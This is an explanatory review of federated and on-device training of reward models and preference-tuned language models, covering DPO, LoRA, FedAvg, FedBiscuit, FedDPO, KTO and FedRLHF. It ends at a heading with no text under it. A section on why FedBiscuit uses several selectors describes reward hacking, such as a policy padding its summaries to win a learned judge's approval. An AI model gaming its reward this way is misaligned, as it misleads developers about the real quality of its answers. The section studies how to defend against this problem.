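# Federated and On-Device Training of Preference and Reward Models

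## Reward models, adapters and federated averaging

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher for answers people prefer. Companies that build chatbots train reward models on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. They then use the scores to steer a language model towards answers that people like. Normally the company gathers all the comparisons on its own servers. In federated learning, each user's device (a client) instead keeps its comparisons and trains a copy of the model on them, and a coordinating server combines the copies into one shared model.

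### One user and two answers

A user might ask the assistant on her phone how to tell her manager about a chronic illness, get two drafts, one formal and one warm, and tap the warm one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, propose a scheme in which the phone keeps the prompt, both drafts and her choice as one preference pair.

The text of such a pair is often private. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million ChatGPT messages donated by paid participants in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found personal health data in 21.3% of conversations from the same pool of donors. A language model did the labelling in both studies, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.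 Deleting the obvious identifiers doesn't help much. After Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users explicitly described themselves, an open-weight model could still infer users' country from the rest with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and their gender with 0.76, although it misclassified half of the women as men. In the survey behind *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), more than 80% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive.

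A person's choice between two answers can also reveal private information, even when the text is public. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that a preference between two answers to a political or ethical question can expose a person's stance, beliefs or group membership. Their privacy guarantee covers only the choice, because they assume that the prompt and answers are public or come from a model. That assumption is reasonable for paid annotators who compare summaries of Reddit posts, but it fits poorly on a phone, where the user writes the prompt.

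Our user will also produce few of these pairs. Each one requires her to read two answers, and people in the middle of a task rarely rate even one. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used a coding chatbot. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%). At that rate, the median donor in Zaman and Hoque's data, who had written 427 prompts, would have produced two or three ratings.

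Research data sets contain more comparisons per person. In Reddit TL;DR, where annotators compare two summaries of a post, 40 annotators have about 3,750 pairs each after the least active are excluded. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses only 100 or 150 pairs from each annotator in its training group, to imitate limited feedback. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses just 25 pairs for each user in the training group and 12 for each new user, taken from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots' answers. The main reason to share training between users is that a dozen pairs is very little data for training a reward model.

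### From a choice to a loss

Training needs a formula that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in this form:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r(x, y) is the score of answer y. In practice r is a language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

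Now write y⁺ for the answer the user preferred and y⁻ for the other. The reward loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the user's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. The loss is 0.13 at a margin of +2, 0.69 at 0, and 2.13 at −2. Its slope is steeper on the negative side (0.88 at −2 against 0.12 at +2), so the pairs the model gets wrong change its weights most.

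The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so if training added 100 to both scores for some prompt, no prediction would change. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts, one whose answers score 101 and 100 and another whose answers score 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but the preferred answer to the second prompt scores far below the rejected answer to the first. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt.

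A reward model judges answers, while a separate language model, the policy, writes them. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train the reward model and then adjust the policy to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs directly. Rafailov and colleagues show that the policy π which does best under the penalized objective satisfies

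r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The term Z(x) depends on the prompt alone and is very expensive to compute. But it is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the policy, with its trainable weights θ, produces answer y to prompt x. π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before training. β sets how strongly the method penalizes departures from the reference. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The expression inside σ is then only 0.14, and the implied probability of the user's choice is 0.53. With a small β, the policy has to move a long way from the reference before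 the loss gets low.

A client using the reward loss trains a reward model, and someone still has to train a policy afterwards, whereas a client using DPO trains the policy directly.

### What a low-rank adapter saves

Either way the model may have billions of weights, too many for a phone to retrain or upload. Most of the systems in this field therefore train an adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original weight matrix W₀ frozen and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

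W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Here r is the rank, a small number such as 8, not the reward. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, A and B together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W₀. A starts random and B starts at zero, so at the first step the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

LoRA greatly reduces training memory and file size. Training with the common Adam optimizer stores a gradient and two further values for every weight it changes, and LoRA changes only A and B. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB and the saved file from 350 GB to 35 MB. Small files matter even more when clients have to send them. For RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model, *FedQuad* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that traffic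 per client and round falls from 1,355 MB to 6 MB.

LoRA saves far less computation. Each training step on an ordinary weight matrix takes three big multiplications: one for the forward pass, one to carry the error signal back to earlier layers, and one to compute the matrix's own gradient. Freezing the matrix removes only the last of these, as *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) explains. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) therefore puts the saving at about a third of the arithmetic. Times measured on server GPUs agree fairly well. Li and colleagues saw the time per batch fall from 1,002 to 699 milliseconds, and Hu and colleagues' throughput figures for GPT-3 imply about a quarter less time per token.

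A 6 MB adapter takes little bandwidth to send, but training it still takes a lot of memory. The device must hold the whole base model and the activations, which are the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. In Li and colleagues' measurements, the activations took up most of the memory.

### A round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging (FedAvg) at Google. Training proceeds in rounds, and Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFedLLM*, carry the scheme over to language models with adapters:

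1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current shared weights w. The clients already have the frozen base model, so only the adapter travels.
2. Each client takes a number of local steps on its own pairs. One local step is the update w ← w − η∇loss, where ∇loss is the gradient on a small batch of pairs and η is the learning rate. The loss can be the reward loss or the DPO loss.
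3. Each client sends its trained weights back. The pairs stay on the device.
4. The server replaces w with a weighted average, w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k, where w_k are the weights from client k, n_k is the number of pairs it holds, and n is the total over the clients in this round.

Suppose one client has 30 preference pairs and another has 10, and for one model weight they return 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. The server computes (30 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2) / 40 = 0.65, whereas a plain average would give 0.5. Weighting by data makes each pair count equally, so clients with more pairs influence the shared model more.

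If every client took part and made just one step on all its data, this average would equal one step of ordinary training on the pooled data. Clients take many steps because communication is slow, and doing so let McMahan and colleagues train with 10 to 100 times fewer rounds. But with many steps the equivalence no longer holds, and the average of two good networks can be a bad network. McMahan and colleagues showed this with two digit classifiers trained on separate sets of 600 images from different random starts. When both classifiers began from the same random start, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either of them. This is why the server begins every round by sending clients the same model.

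Averaging the adapters' A matrices and B matrices separately does not give the average of their products BA. For example, if one client returned A = B = 1 and another returned A = B = −1, both products would be 1, but the averaged matrices and their product would be 0. The discrepancy is small while clients stay close to their common starting point and grows as they move apart.

Preference data fits federated averaging poorly in one respect, because people don't produce preference pairs through ordinary typing. McMahan and colleagues had in mind phone keyboards and photo collections, where ordinary use supplies the labels. On a keyboard, for example, the next word a person types is the correct answer. The privacy argument applies better to preference data, since the server never receives the pairs. However, the returned weights still carry information about the pairs, so designers often add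 secure aggregation, a protocol that gives the server the sum of the clients' updates but no single update.

### Different prompts and opposite preferences

Suppose one user asks mostly about medication and another mostly about football, but they would agree on which response is better in every pair of responses. A single reward model can be right for both users, and each gains from the other's pairs. Averaging may take more rounds when topics differ like this, because each client's local steps pull the model towards its own topics.

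Opposite preferences are a different problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes two users who see the same formal and casual answers and choose differently. No function r(x, y) can rank that pair correctly for both of them. Their combined loss at margin m is −log σ(m) − log σ(−m), which is lowest at m = 0, so the best shared model gives the two answers equal scores. With three users on one side and one on the other, the loss is lowest at m = log 3, about 1.1. The model then assigns the majority's choice a probability of 0.75 and always ranks the pair wrongly for the fourth user. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent stable disagreement between users, so it fits the disagreement as if it were random noise in one person's choices.

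*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) classifies this as data with the same features but different labels, and suggests that some form of personalization may be essential to handle it. Real users presumably differ in both their inputs and their labels, as Wu and colleagues assume. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* that the usual personalized methods work well when users' inputs differ but struggle when their labels conflict.

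Ignoring such differences reduces a single model's accuracy more on some datasets than on others. Xu and colleagues compared one Bradley-Terry model for everyone with the personalized method from *One Adapts to Any*, training both on the same labelled pairs on a central server. On Reddit TL;DR, with 100 pairs per user, personalization raised accuracy for users in the training group from 63.2% to 70.0%. On Chatbot Arena, with 25 pairs per user, accuracy went from 80.3% to 80.7%, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs. Arena users may disagree less, or 25 pairs may be too few to learn how one person's preferences differ from other people's, and this comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

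### On one device, across devices, and for one person

Training on one device alone, training a shared model across devices, and personalizing a shared model can occur separately, but discussions of "on-device personalization" often conflate them.

A phone can personalize a model without federated training by fine-tuning it on its owner's data and keeping the result. Geyko and colleagues do this on an iPhone 17 Pro, using a user's past product reviews rather than preference pairs. The phone starts from a model that already contains a task adapter, which can be trained once on a server from many users' records, and adds a second adapter for its owner.

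With FedAvg alone, many devices contribute to training and all receive the same model, so users who disagree share whatever compromise the averaging produces.

A shared model can be personalized for each user without phones or federation. Xu and colleagues do it entirely on a server. Kim and colleagues use federated training to build a shared reward model, then fine-tune it locally for each client.

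Most published federated experiments simulate the clients, and few use phones. A server holds all the data, divides it into portions, and trains on each portion as if it sat on a separate device. Ye and colleagues report one to two hours of training per client for 100 rounds, on a single GPU. Kim and colleagues use 40 simulated clients with assigned tastes, and 34 real annotators from Reddit TL;DR whose choices were already in a public data set. These experiments can test whether averaging works when preferences conflict, but they provide very little evidence about whether a phone has the memory, battery and cooling to do its share of the training.

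The systems in the following sections personalize in four ways. In local fine-tuning, each client trains the finished shared model further on its own pairs. With private parts, which *Towards Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) calls parameter decoupling, the server averages some weights while each client keeps the others, such as a second adapter, private. With clusters, the server groups clients whose preferences seem similar and trains a separate model for each group. With a user vector, everyone shares one reward model that also takes a short list of numbers describing the user, so the score r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u) and two people can get different scores for the same answer.

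## FedBis and FedBiscuit, a shared judge of answers trained across users

The phone in the earlier example is part of a scheme where users jointly train a judge of answers, which the server uses to improve its chatbot. *On the Client Preference of LLM Fine-tuning in Federated Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two forms of this scheme. FedBis trains one judge on all users' preferences. FedBiscuit divides the users into groups, trains a judge for each group and combines the judges' choices by vote. In 2025 the same team published a revised paper with mostly new experiments at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They present their test data there as the first benchmark for federated RLHF. The two papers report different results on which system writes better summaries.

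### One sequence instead of two

To train an ordinary reward model, a client runs it twice for every preference pair, once on the prompt with each answer. Because the loss compares the two scores, the client must hold the activations of both runs in memory. Wu and colleagues consider this too heavy for a user's device. They replace the reward model with a binary selector, a language model that reads the prompt and both answers in one sequence and outputs the letter A or B. The client then holds the activations of only one run.

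The saving depends on the length of the prompt. For a prompt of p tokens (pieces of words) and two answers of a tokens each, a reward model processes 2p + 2a tokens per pair and a selector processes p + 2a. With a 400-token Reddit post and two 40-token summaries, the reward model processes 880 tokens and the selector 480. With a 20-token question and two 300-token answers, the counts are 640 and 620, so the selector saves almost nothing. Wu and colleagues base their argument for the saving on the structure of the computation and report no measured times.

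Separating the judge from the policy gives a larger saving. A client that runs DPO has to train the policy, whatever its size. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, clients trained a judge with 0.5 billion parameters, which the server then used to improve a policy with 7 billion.

A model that compares two answers can learn a position bias, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. Each client therefore turns every pair into two training examples, one with the preferred answer first, where the correct letter is A, and one with it second, where the correct letter is B. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the selector gives to the correct letter. A selector that always gave A a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.11 on one example and 2.30 on the other, an average of 1.20, whereas one that always gave each letter 0.5 would have an average loss of 0.69. Training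 on both orders therefore discourages this bias. The extra examples don't lengthen a round, because each client takes 30 local steps however many examples it has.

Wu and colleagues write that the two copies eliminate position effects, but that claim seems too strong. The server later shows the selector each pair in only one order, so any remaining bias affects the labels.

### Labelling the policy's own answers

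FedBis trains the selector by federated averaging. Once training ends, the server needs a way to pass the selector's judgement on to the policy. The usual reinforcement learning algorithms need a score for each answer, and a selector doesn't produce one. The server instead builds a new set of preference pairs:

1. It takes prompts of its own that carry no preference labels.
2. The policy writes several answers to each prompt. Two answers give one pair, and four give six.
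3. The selector picks the better answer in every pair.
4. The server runs DPO on the labelled pairs.

This stage uses no text from users. The server gets information about their preferences only through the selector's weights. Wu and colleagues suggest adding secure aggregation to FedBis.

The labels are less detailed than the selector's output, since a probability of 0.51 for A produces the same label as a probability of 0.99. When three users disagree with a fourth, as in the earlier example, the label records only the majority's choice. Wu and colleagues list the forced choice as a limitation in the first paper, because some answers are about equally good.

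### Groups of users and a vote

FedBiscuit keeps U selectors, where U is odd so that a vote cannot tie. All of them are adapters on the same frozen base model. The aim is to minimize

Σ_m p_m · min_u F_m(φ_u)

where φ_u is selector u, F_m(φ_u) is its loss on client m's pairs, and p_m is the weight of client m, with all the weights adding up to 1. Only the selector that suits a client best counts towards that client's loss. A further condition requires the groups to be the same size, give or take one client.

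Training begins with a warm-up in which the server trains the selectors one after another, each for 50 rounds as in FedBis, on randomly drawn clients. The selectors start from identical weights, so they differ after the warm-up only because different clients happened to take part. The first grouping depends on these chance differences.

The server then groups the clients. It sends every selector to every client, and each client computes each selector's average loss on pairs held back from training. The client reports these losses, which reveal something about the user's preferences, and the server assigns the client to the selector with the lowest loss. This tends to produce uneven groups. A selector with few clients may overfit to them, and a selector with none would stay barely trained, yet its vote would still count. So the server limits the largest group to an equal share of the clients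 and moves the surplus clients to selectors that fit them less well, repeating this until the groups are even. It regroups all clients every 50 rounds in the summary experiment and every 100 rounds in the question-answering experiment.

Regrouping adds a lot of communication. With 53 clients and three selectors, seven regroupings require 1,113 adapter downloads on top of the 2,500 in ordinary training. Every client also has to be reachable during regrouping, even those not taking part in the current round.

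Between regroupings, the server samples clients as usual, and each trains its own group's selector. The server combines the results with

new φ_u = (1 − Σ p_m) φ_u + Σ p_m φ_u^m

where φ_u^m is the selector that client m returned, and both sums run over the sampled clients in group u. Five sampled clients spread over three groups leave each selector with fewer than two on average, and sometimes with none. Wu and colleagues argue that plain averaging works badly when the number of clients varies like this, so their rule keeps part of the old selector. As printed, though, it keeps nearly all of it. If the 53 clients have equal weights, two returning clients replace 2/53 of the selector, or about 4%, while FedBis replaces the whole selector in every round. If the code follows the formula, FedBiscuit's selectors learn far more slowly after the warm-up.

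At labelling time each selector votes for an answer, and the answer with more votes wins. Each vote represents a group, although Wu and colleagues describe the winner as the answer most clients favour. Suppose the groups have 18, 18 and 17 members and each selector follows its group's majority. If ten people in each of the first two groups prefer an answer and nobody in the third does, that answer wins with 20 supporters out of 53.

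Equal group sizes also work poorly when users' preferences are unevenly split. If 13 of the 53 users want detailed summaries and the other 40 want short ones, at least four of those 40 must join the 13 to fill a group of 17. The other two selectors then outvote that group's selector whenever length decides the choice.

### Why several selectors

FedBiscuit is also meant to reduce reward hacking. A judge trained on a limited set of comparisons only approximates what people like. If it has learned that longer summaries usually win, a policy can score higher by padding its summaries. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking broadly, as behaviour that earns reward from the learned judge in a way that the policy's principal, the person or organization it serves, would not endorse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates one measurable case,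 overoptimization, with two curves. As the policy trains, the learned reward keeps rising, while true preference levels off and may then fall.

Wu and colleagues expect several selectors to help because a trick that works on one may not work on a majority. That holds only if the selectors make different mistakes. FedBiscuit's selectors share a base model and a starting point, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), one of the two works that inspired the design, found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and analysed several hacks that the ensembles failed to prevent.

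An ensemble of quite different judges can still fail. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward for a solution to a school mathematics problem was the average verdict of four models from different developers. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. Some evidence supports FedBiscuit's use of adapters. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members shared everything except a final linear layer.

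The policy in Wu and colleagues' pipeline also has fairly little opportunity to hack its judge. The server collects answers from the starting policy and labels them once. DPO can teach the policy the selectors' mistakes, but the policy never gets feedback from the selectors on new answers.

The evidence that FedBiscuit reduces reward hacking is weak. In the first paper, Wu and colleagues had the selectors choose the best of several summaries at different points in their training, and another model, Auto-J, rated the choices. The ratings peaked and then declined for FedBis and for a selector trained centrally on the pooled data, while FedBiscuit's were still rising after 500 rounds. But these ratings track the selectors' training, and a selector that gets worse with more training may be overfitting. To show reward hacking, a study would have to track the policy's training and find that the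 selectors preferred its answers more often as their quality fell.

Slower training could also explain why FedBiscuit peaks later. Its three selectors share the same 500 rounds, so each gets about a third as many client updates as the single FedBis selector. The ICLR paper omits the curve and reports the best saved checkpoint of each policy, which would hide a late decline.

### The two test sets

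For summaries, Wu and colleagues used the Reddit TL;DR comparisons, which record real people's choices, and made each of 53 annotators a client. The most active annotator has 12,985 of the 92,858 pairs, and the least active has only one, which cannot be used for both training and validation. Five clients took part in each round.

The question-answering experiments used SHP, a data set of Reddit questions with answers from other users, in which the preferred answer is the one with more likes. About 261,000 answer pairs were divided among 200 simulated clients at random but unevenly by subject, so one client might hold mostly cooking questions and another mostly physics. Ten clients took part in each round.

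The SHP clients ask about different topics, but the data doesn't give them different tastes, since every label comes from a crowd's votes. The experiment can test whether averaging works across different prompts, but it provides little evidence about users who disagree over the same two answers.

The policies in the ICLR paper were Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B, both already trained to follow instructions. The selectors started from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 or from the same two base models as the policies. Auto-J compared the policies' summaries of 6,553 posts with human-written summaries. On the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test set, GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' answers with GPT-4's, with a correction for length.

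### Summaries

The table shows the percentage of posts on which Auto-J preferred the policy's summary to the human-written one. It includes FedDPO, in which clients train the policy directly with DPO, for comparison.

| Selector | Method | Gemma-2B policy | LLaMA-2-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | starting policy | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| none | FedDPO | 49.0 | 77.0 |
| Qwen-2-0.5B | FedBis | 86.7 | 89.6 |
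| Qwen-2-0.5B | FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | 78.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen-2-0.5B | FedBiscuit, 5 selectors | 74.0 | 82.0 |
| Gemma-2B | FedBis | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-2B | FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | 83.8 | 91.3 |
| Gemma-2B | FedBiscuit, 5 selectors | 83.1 | 89.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | FedBis | 82.6 | 91.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | 81.9 | 90.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | FedBiscuit, 5 selectors | 79.3 | 90.5 |

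Every version of FedBis and FedBiscuit beats the starting policy by 5 to 19 percentage points when Auto-J judges the summaries.

Grouping the users often gives worse results. FedBis beats FedBiscuit with three selectors in four of the six combinations of selector and policy models, by 8 points in one case. FedBiscuit does worse with five selectors than with three in all six. With a LLaMA-2 selector, the gaps between FedBis and three-selector FedBiscuit are about a point, which is close to the difference that could arise by chance from the choice of test posts.

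Wu and colleagues explain that the TL;DR annotators met periodically to agree on standards, so there was little disagreement for the groups to separate. This is plausible, but *One Adapts to Any* raised accuracy on the same data by modelling annotators individually, so some disagreement must remain. Each selector also gets fewer updates than FedBis, which could account for the result too and would explain why five selectors do worse than three. Training every selector with as many updates as FedBis gets would help separate the two explanations.

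The first paper ranked FedBis and FedBiscuit in the opposite order from the ICLR paper. With LLaMA-2 as both selector and policy, FedBiscuit won 80.7% of comparisons and FedBis 71.4% in the first paper. In the ICLR paper, FedBiscuit won 90.8% and FedBis 91.9% with the same pairing. Between the papers, the team changed the policy's earlier training, the batch size and the sampling of answers, among other things, and any of these changes may have reversed the order.

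### What Auto-J rewards

The first paper also measured how often the selectors agreed with human annotators, which is a more direct test of a preference model. The centrally trained selector agreed 73.1% of the time, FedBiscuit 70.5% and FedBis 70.4%. Keeping the pairs on the clients lowered agreement by between two and three points, which seems a modest loss.

These agreement rates predict the win rates poorly. FedBiscuit and FedBis agree with people almost equally often, yet their policies' win rates differ by nine percentage points. The central selector agrees with people most often, but its policy's win rate was 78.9%, slightly below FedBiscuit's. Wu and colleagues suggest that the central selector had overfitted to the kind of summaries in its training data. Another possibility is that Auto-J rewards qualities the annotators cared less about.

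Several other results suggest that style strongly affects Auto-J's ratings. Before any preference training, the Gemma and LLaMA policies in the ICLR paper already beat the human summaries in 67% and 77% of cases. After clients trained these policies to imitate the preferred summaries, the win rate fell to about 28%. In the first paper, a LLaMA-2 model fine-tuned on Reddit users' own summaries had a win rate of 30%. Auto-J seems to rate a chatbot's tidy paragraph above the clipped style of a Reddit summary, whatever the annotators thought of either.

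The results by selector size are also hard to explain. For the Gemma policy, FedBis reaches 86.7% with the smallest Qwen-2 selector, 82.5% with a Qwen-2 selector three times as large, and only 77.3% with a Gemma-2B selector. If larger models are better judges, as would normally be expected, then better judges are producing policies that Auto-J rates as worse. The ICLR paper doesn't report how well the selectors agree with people, which could have shown whether the larger ones are better judges. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask people to rate the policies' summaries.

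### Questions

The gains on AlpacaEval are much smaller. Gemma-2B's win rate against GPT-4 rises from 2.4% to 4.6% at best, with FedBis. LLaMA-2-7B goes from 4.8% to 5.6% with three FedBiscuit selectors. The reported margins are mostly about ±0.3 points, so Gemma's improvement is clear but LLaMA's is doubtful.

Wu and colleagues' results barely support their conclusion that FedBiscuit is the better method for answering questions. They tried three sets of unlabelled prompts with each of the two policies. FedBis and FedBiscuit with three selectors each did better in three of the six cases, mostly by less than the margins of error. FedBiscuit with five selectors beat FedBis in four of the six. Differences in clients' preferences can't explain FedBiscuit's wins, because the SHP clients don't differ in their preferences.

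The choice of prompts mattered about as much as the choice of method. Both policies did best with prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety data set that supplied about 44,600 prompts, far more than the Reddit questions supplied. Generating four answers per prompt instead of two did not consistently help.

### The comparison with FedDPO

The most striking evidence for a separate judge is FedDPO's fall from 67.3% to 49.0% on summaries with Gemma. Wu and colleagues write that all their baselines dropped by at least 20%, but FedDPO stayed level at 77.0% on summaries with LLaMA-2-7B. On questions, it improved slightly with both starting policies.

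The comparison changes both the summaries and the source of their labels. FedDPO trains the policy on the summaries in the TL;DR data, which other models and people wrote, while FedBis trains it on summaries the policy wrote itself, labelled by the selector. Wu and colleagues suggest that FedDPO does badly because DPO works best when the pairs resemble what the policy already writes. If they're right, much of FedBis's advantage comes from using the policy's own answers, and the federated selector may contribute less than it appears to in the table. Labelling the same answers with an untrained selector would show how much the users' preferences add.

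On a real phone, this advantage might largely disappear. In the deployment Wu and colleagues describe, the assistant writes both drafts and the user picks one. If the assistant is the policy being trained, FedDPO's clients would also train it on its own answers. FedBis would still let the phone use a smaller model.

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later compared the two systems and found no such gap. It trained both on HH-RLHF, with half of the clients holding comparisons about helpfulness and the other half comparisons about harmlessness. Across two base models and three client counts, FedBiscuit and FedDPO stayed within 2.3 points of each other on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and each was sometimes ahead. Koo and colleagues ran the two as baselines for their own method, so they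 had little reason to tune either, but the result suggests that the collapse on Gemma summaries depends on the data and settings.

### One policy for everyone

Both systems end with a single policy. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) describes FedBiscuit's selectors as a voting committee that supervises one language model on the server, and Kim and colleagues call the result a consensus. A user who likes detailed summaries may help train a selector that chooses them. But if the other two selectors choose short ones, the server labels the short summary as better, and she receives a policy trained to write short summaries.

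FedBiscuit's groups reduce the conflict within each selector, and when the selectors disagree, the majority vote decides. The server could instead train one policy per group, or a phone could use its group's selector to choose among several drafts, but Wu and colleagues try neither. Kim and colleagues later found that FedBiscuit's group models are poor starting points for fine-tuning a reward model to one user.

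## FedDPO and FedRLHF, one shared language model trained on users' preferences

In FedDPO and FedRLHF, each client trains the policy itself, and the server only averages the results. They have no shared judge, unlike FedBis and FedBiscuit, where users train a judge and the server trains the policy. Training the policy on the client requires more computation on the phone, and all users still receive the same chatbot.

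### What a FedDPO client does

Ye and colleagues introduced FedDPO in OpenFedLLM, their open-source code for federated training of language models. Each client stores its preference pairs, the current adapter, and a frozen 7-billion-parameter base model that can already follow instructions. This model is also the reference in the DPO loss for every client and round, so a client can compute the reference probabilities by running the base model with the adapter switched off, without needing a second model. Because the reference never changes, the client can compute the two probabilities for each pair once and store them.

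In each round, a client takes ten local steps on batches of 32 pairs. It then returns only the adapter, which has 4.2 million weights (about 8 MB at two bytes per weight), compared with the base model's 6.7 billion.

Ye and colleagues chose DPO over reinforcement learning because RLHF's two stages make federated training tedious, and because RLHF is unstable and a run is hard to debug or restart when the data is on other people's devices. FedBis avoids most of the tedium by federating only the judge, so instability seems the better argument for DPO.

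The tests of FedDPO used two public data sets, divided at random among five simulated clients, two of which took part in each round. On UltraFeedback, a collection of scored chatbot answers, federated averaging raised the model's score on the conversation test MT-Bench from 4.05 to 4.52 out of 10, compared with 4.35 for a client training alone. On the second data set, HH-RLHF, it raised the model's refusal rate for harmful requests in the AdvBench test from 15.6% to 39.0%, compared with 31.4% for a client training alone.

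In Ye and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, plain FedAvg was the only federated algorithm that beat local training on every measure, though they write that all the ones they tried did. SCAFFOLD, which corrects clients' steps when their data differ, scored 4.16 on MT-Bench, below the client that trained alone.

Each client also held far more preference data than a phone would, about 12,400 UltraFeedback pairs or 32,200 HH-RLHF pairs. Because the data was split randomly, every client had roughly the same mix of preferences, so the experiment shows the benefit of more data but can't show what happens when users disagree. Ye and colleagues leave clashing values as an open problem and suggest grouping clients with similar values.

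### Single ratings instead of pairs

Pairs ask more of the user and require the assistant to write two drafts instead of one, which takes time and battery. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, needs only one answer and a label of good or bad, which a thumbs-up button can supply. Like DPO, it measures how much more probable an answer is under the policy than under the reference. Its loss pushes this quantity above a baseline for good answers and below it for bad ones. The Google developers mentioned earlier rated single turns, so KTO could use their few ratings, but DPO could not.

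Spadea and Seneviratne (2025), in *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on Alpaca-7B, using Chatbot Arena conversations grouped by user. They split every DPO pair into two KTO examples, one good and one bad. With FedAvg, the results were:

| Test | Before training | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn (out of 10) | 7.51 | 7.84 | 8.14 |
| Vicuna questions (out of 10) | 7.51 | 8.03 | 8.51 |
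| AdvBench (out of 100) | 9.62 | 12.50 | 15.77 |

They repeated the comparison with six other ways of combining clients' updates, and KTO did better in all 21 cases.

In another run, Spadea and Seneviratne distributed the KTO examples randomly among clients, so the good and bad answers to a prompt could end up on different clients. DPO can't train on data split this way. KTO still beat the original DPO scores in 20 of the 21 cases. However, shuffling the examples also makes the clients more alike, which should make averaging easier. This run therefore isn't evidence that KTO works well when users disagree.

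KTO's lead is consistent, but it may not carry over to real ratings. A "bad" answer in this experiment is one that lost a comparison, and it may still have been good. Real users might press thumbs-down only when something has gone wrong, which would make the mix of labels quite different. An open model, JudgeLM-13B, graded the two conversation tests, and its grades weren't checked against human judgments. Spadea and Seneviratne didn't measure memory or computing time. KTO requires less effort from the user and no second draft, but the client still has to train the full policy.

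### FedRLHF: reinforcement learning on every client

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, run the reinforcement learning that Ye and colleagues avoided. A round works as follows:

1. The server sends the current policy to all clients.
2. Each client lets the policy act, for example by writing answers, and collects its user's feedback.
3. The client computes a reward, R = R⁰ + λH. R⁰ is an intrinsic reward that needs no user, such as a score for fluency. H is the user's feedback as a number, and λ sets how much it counts.
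4. The client adjusts the policy to earn more reward, and repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of local steps.
5. The client returns the change in its weights, and the server adds the plain average of all the changes to the shared policy.

A user can't rate every answer that training requires, so a client may also train a small reward model on the feedback it has.

Each broadcast replaces the client's locally trained weights, and the algorithm ends with one shared policy. Fan and colleagues describe the method as personalized because each client's reward includes its own user's feedback, but a user gets a personal model only if the phone keeps its local weights, which they mention as an option.

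### What the FedRLHF guarantee allows

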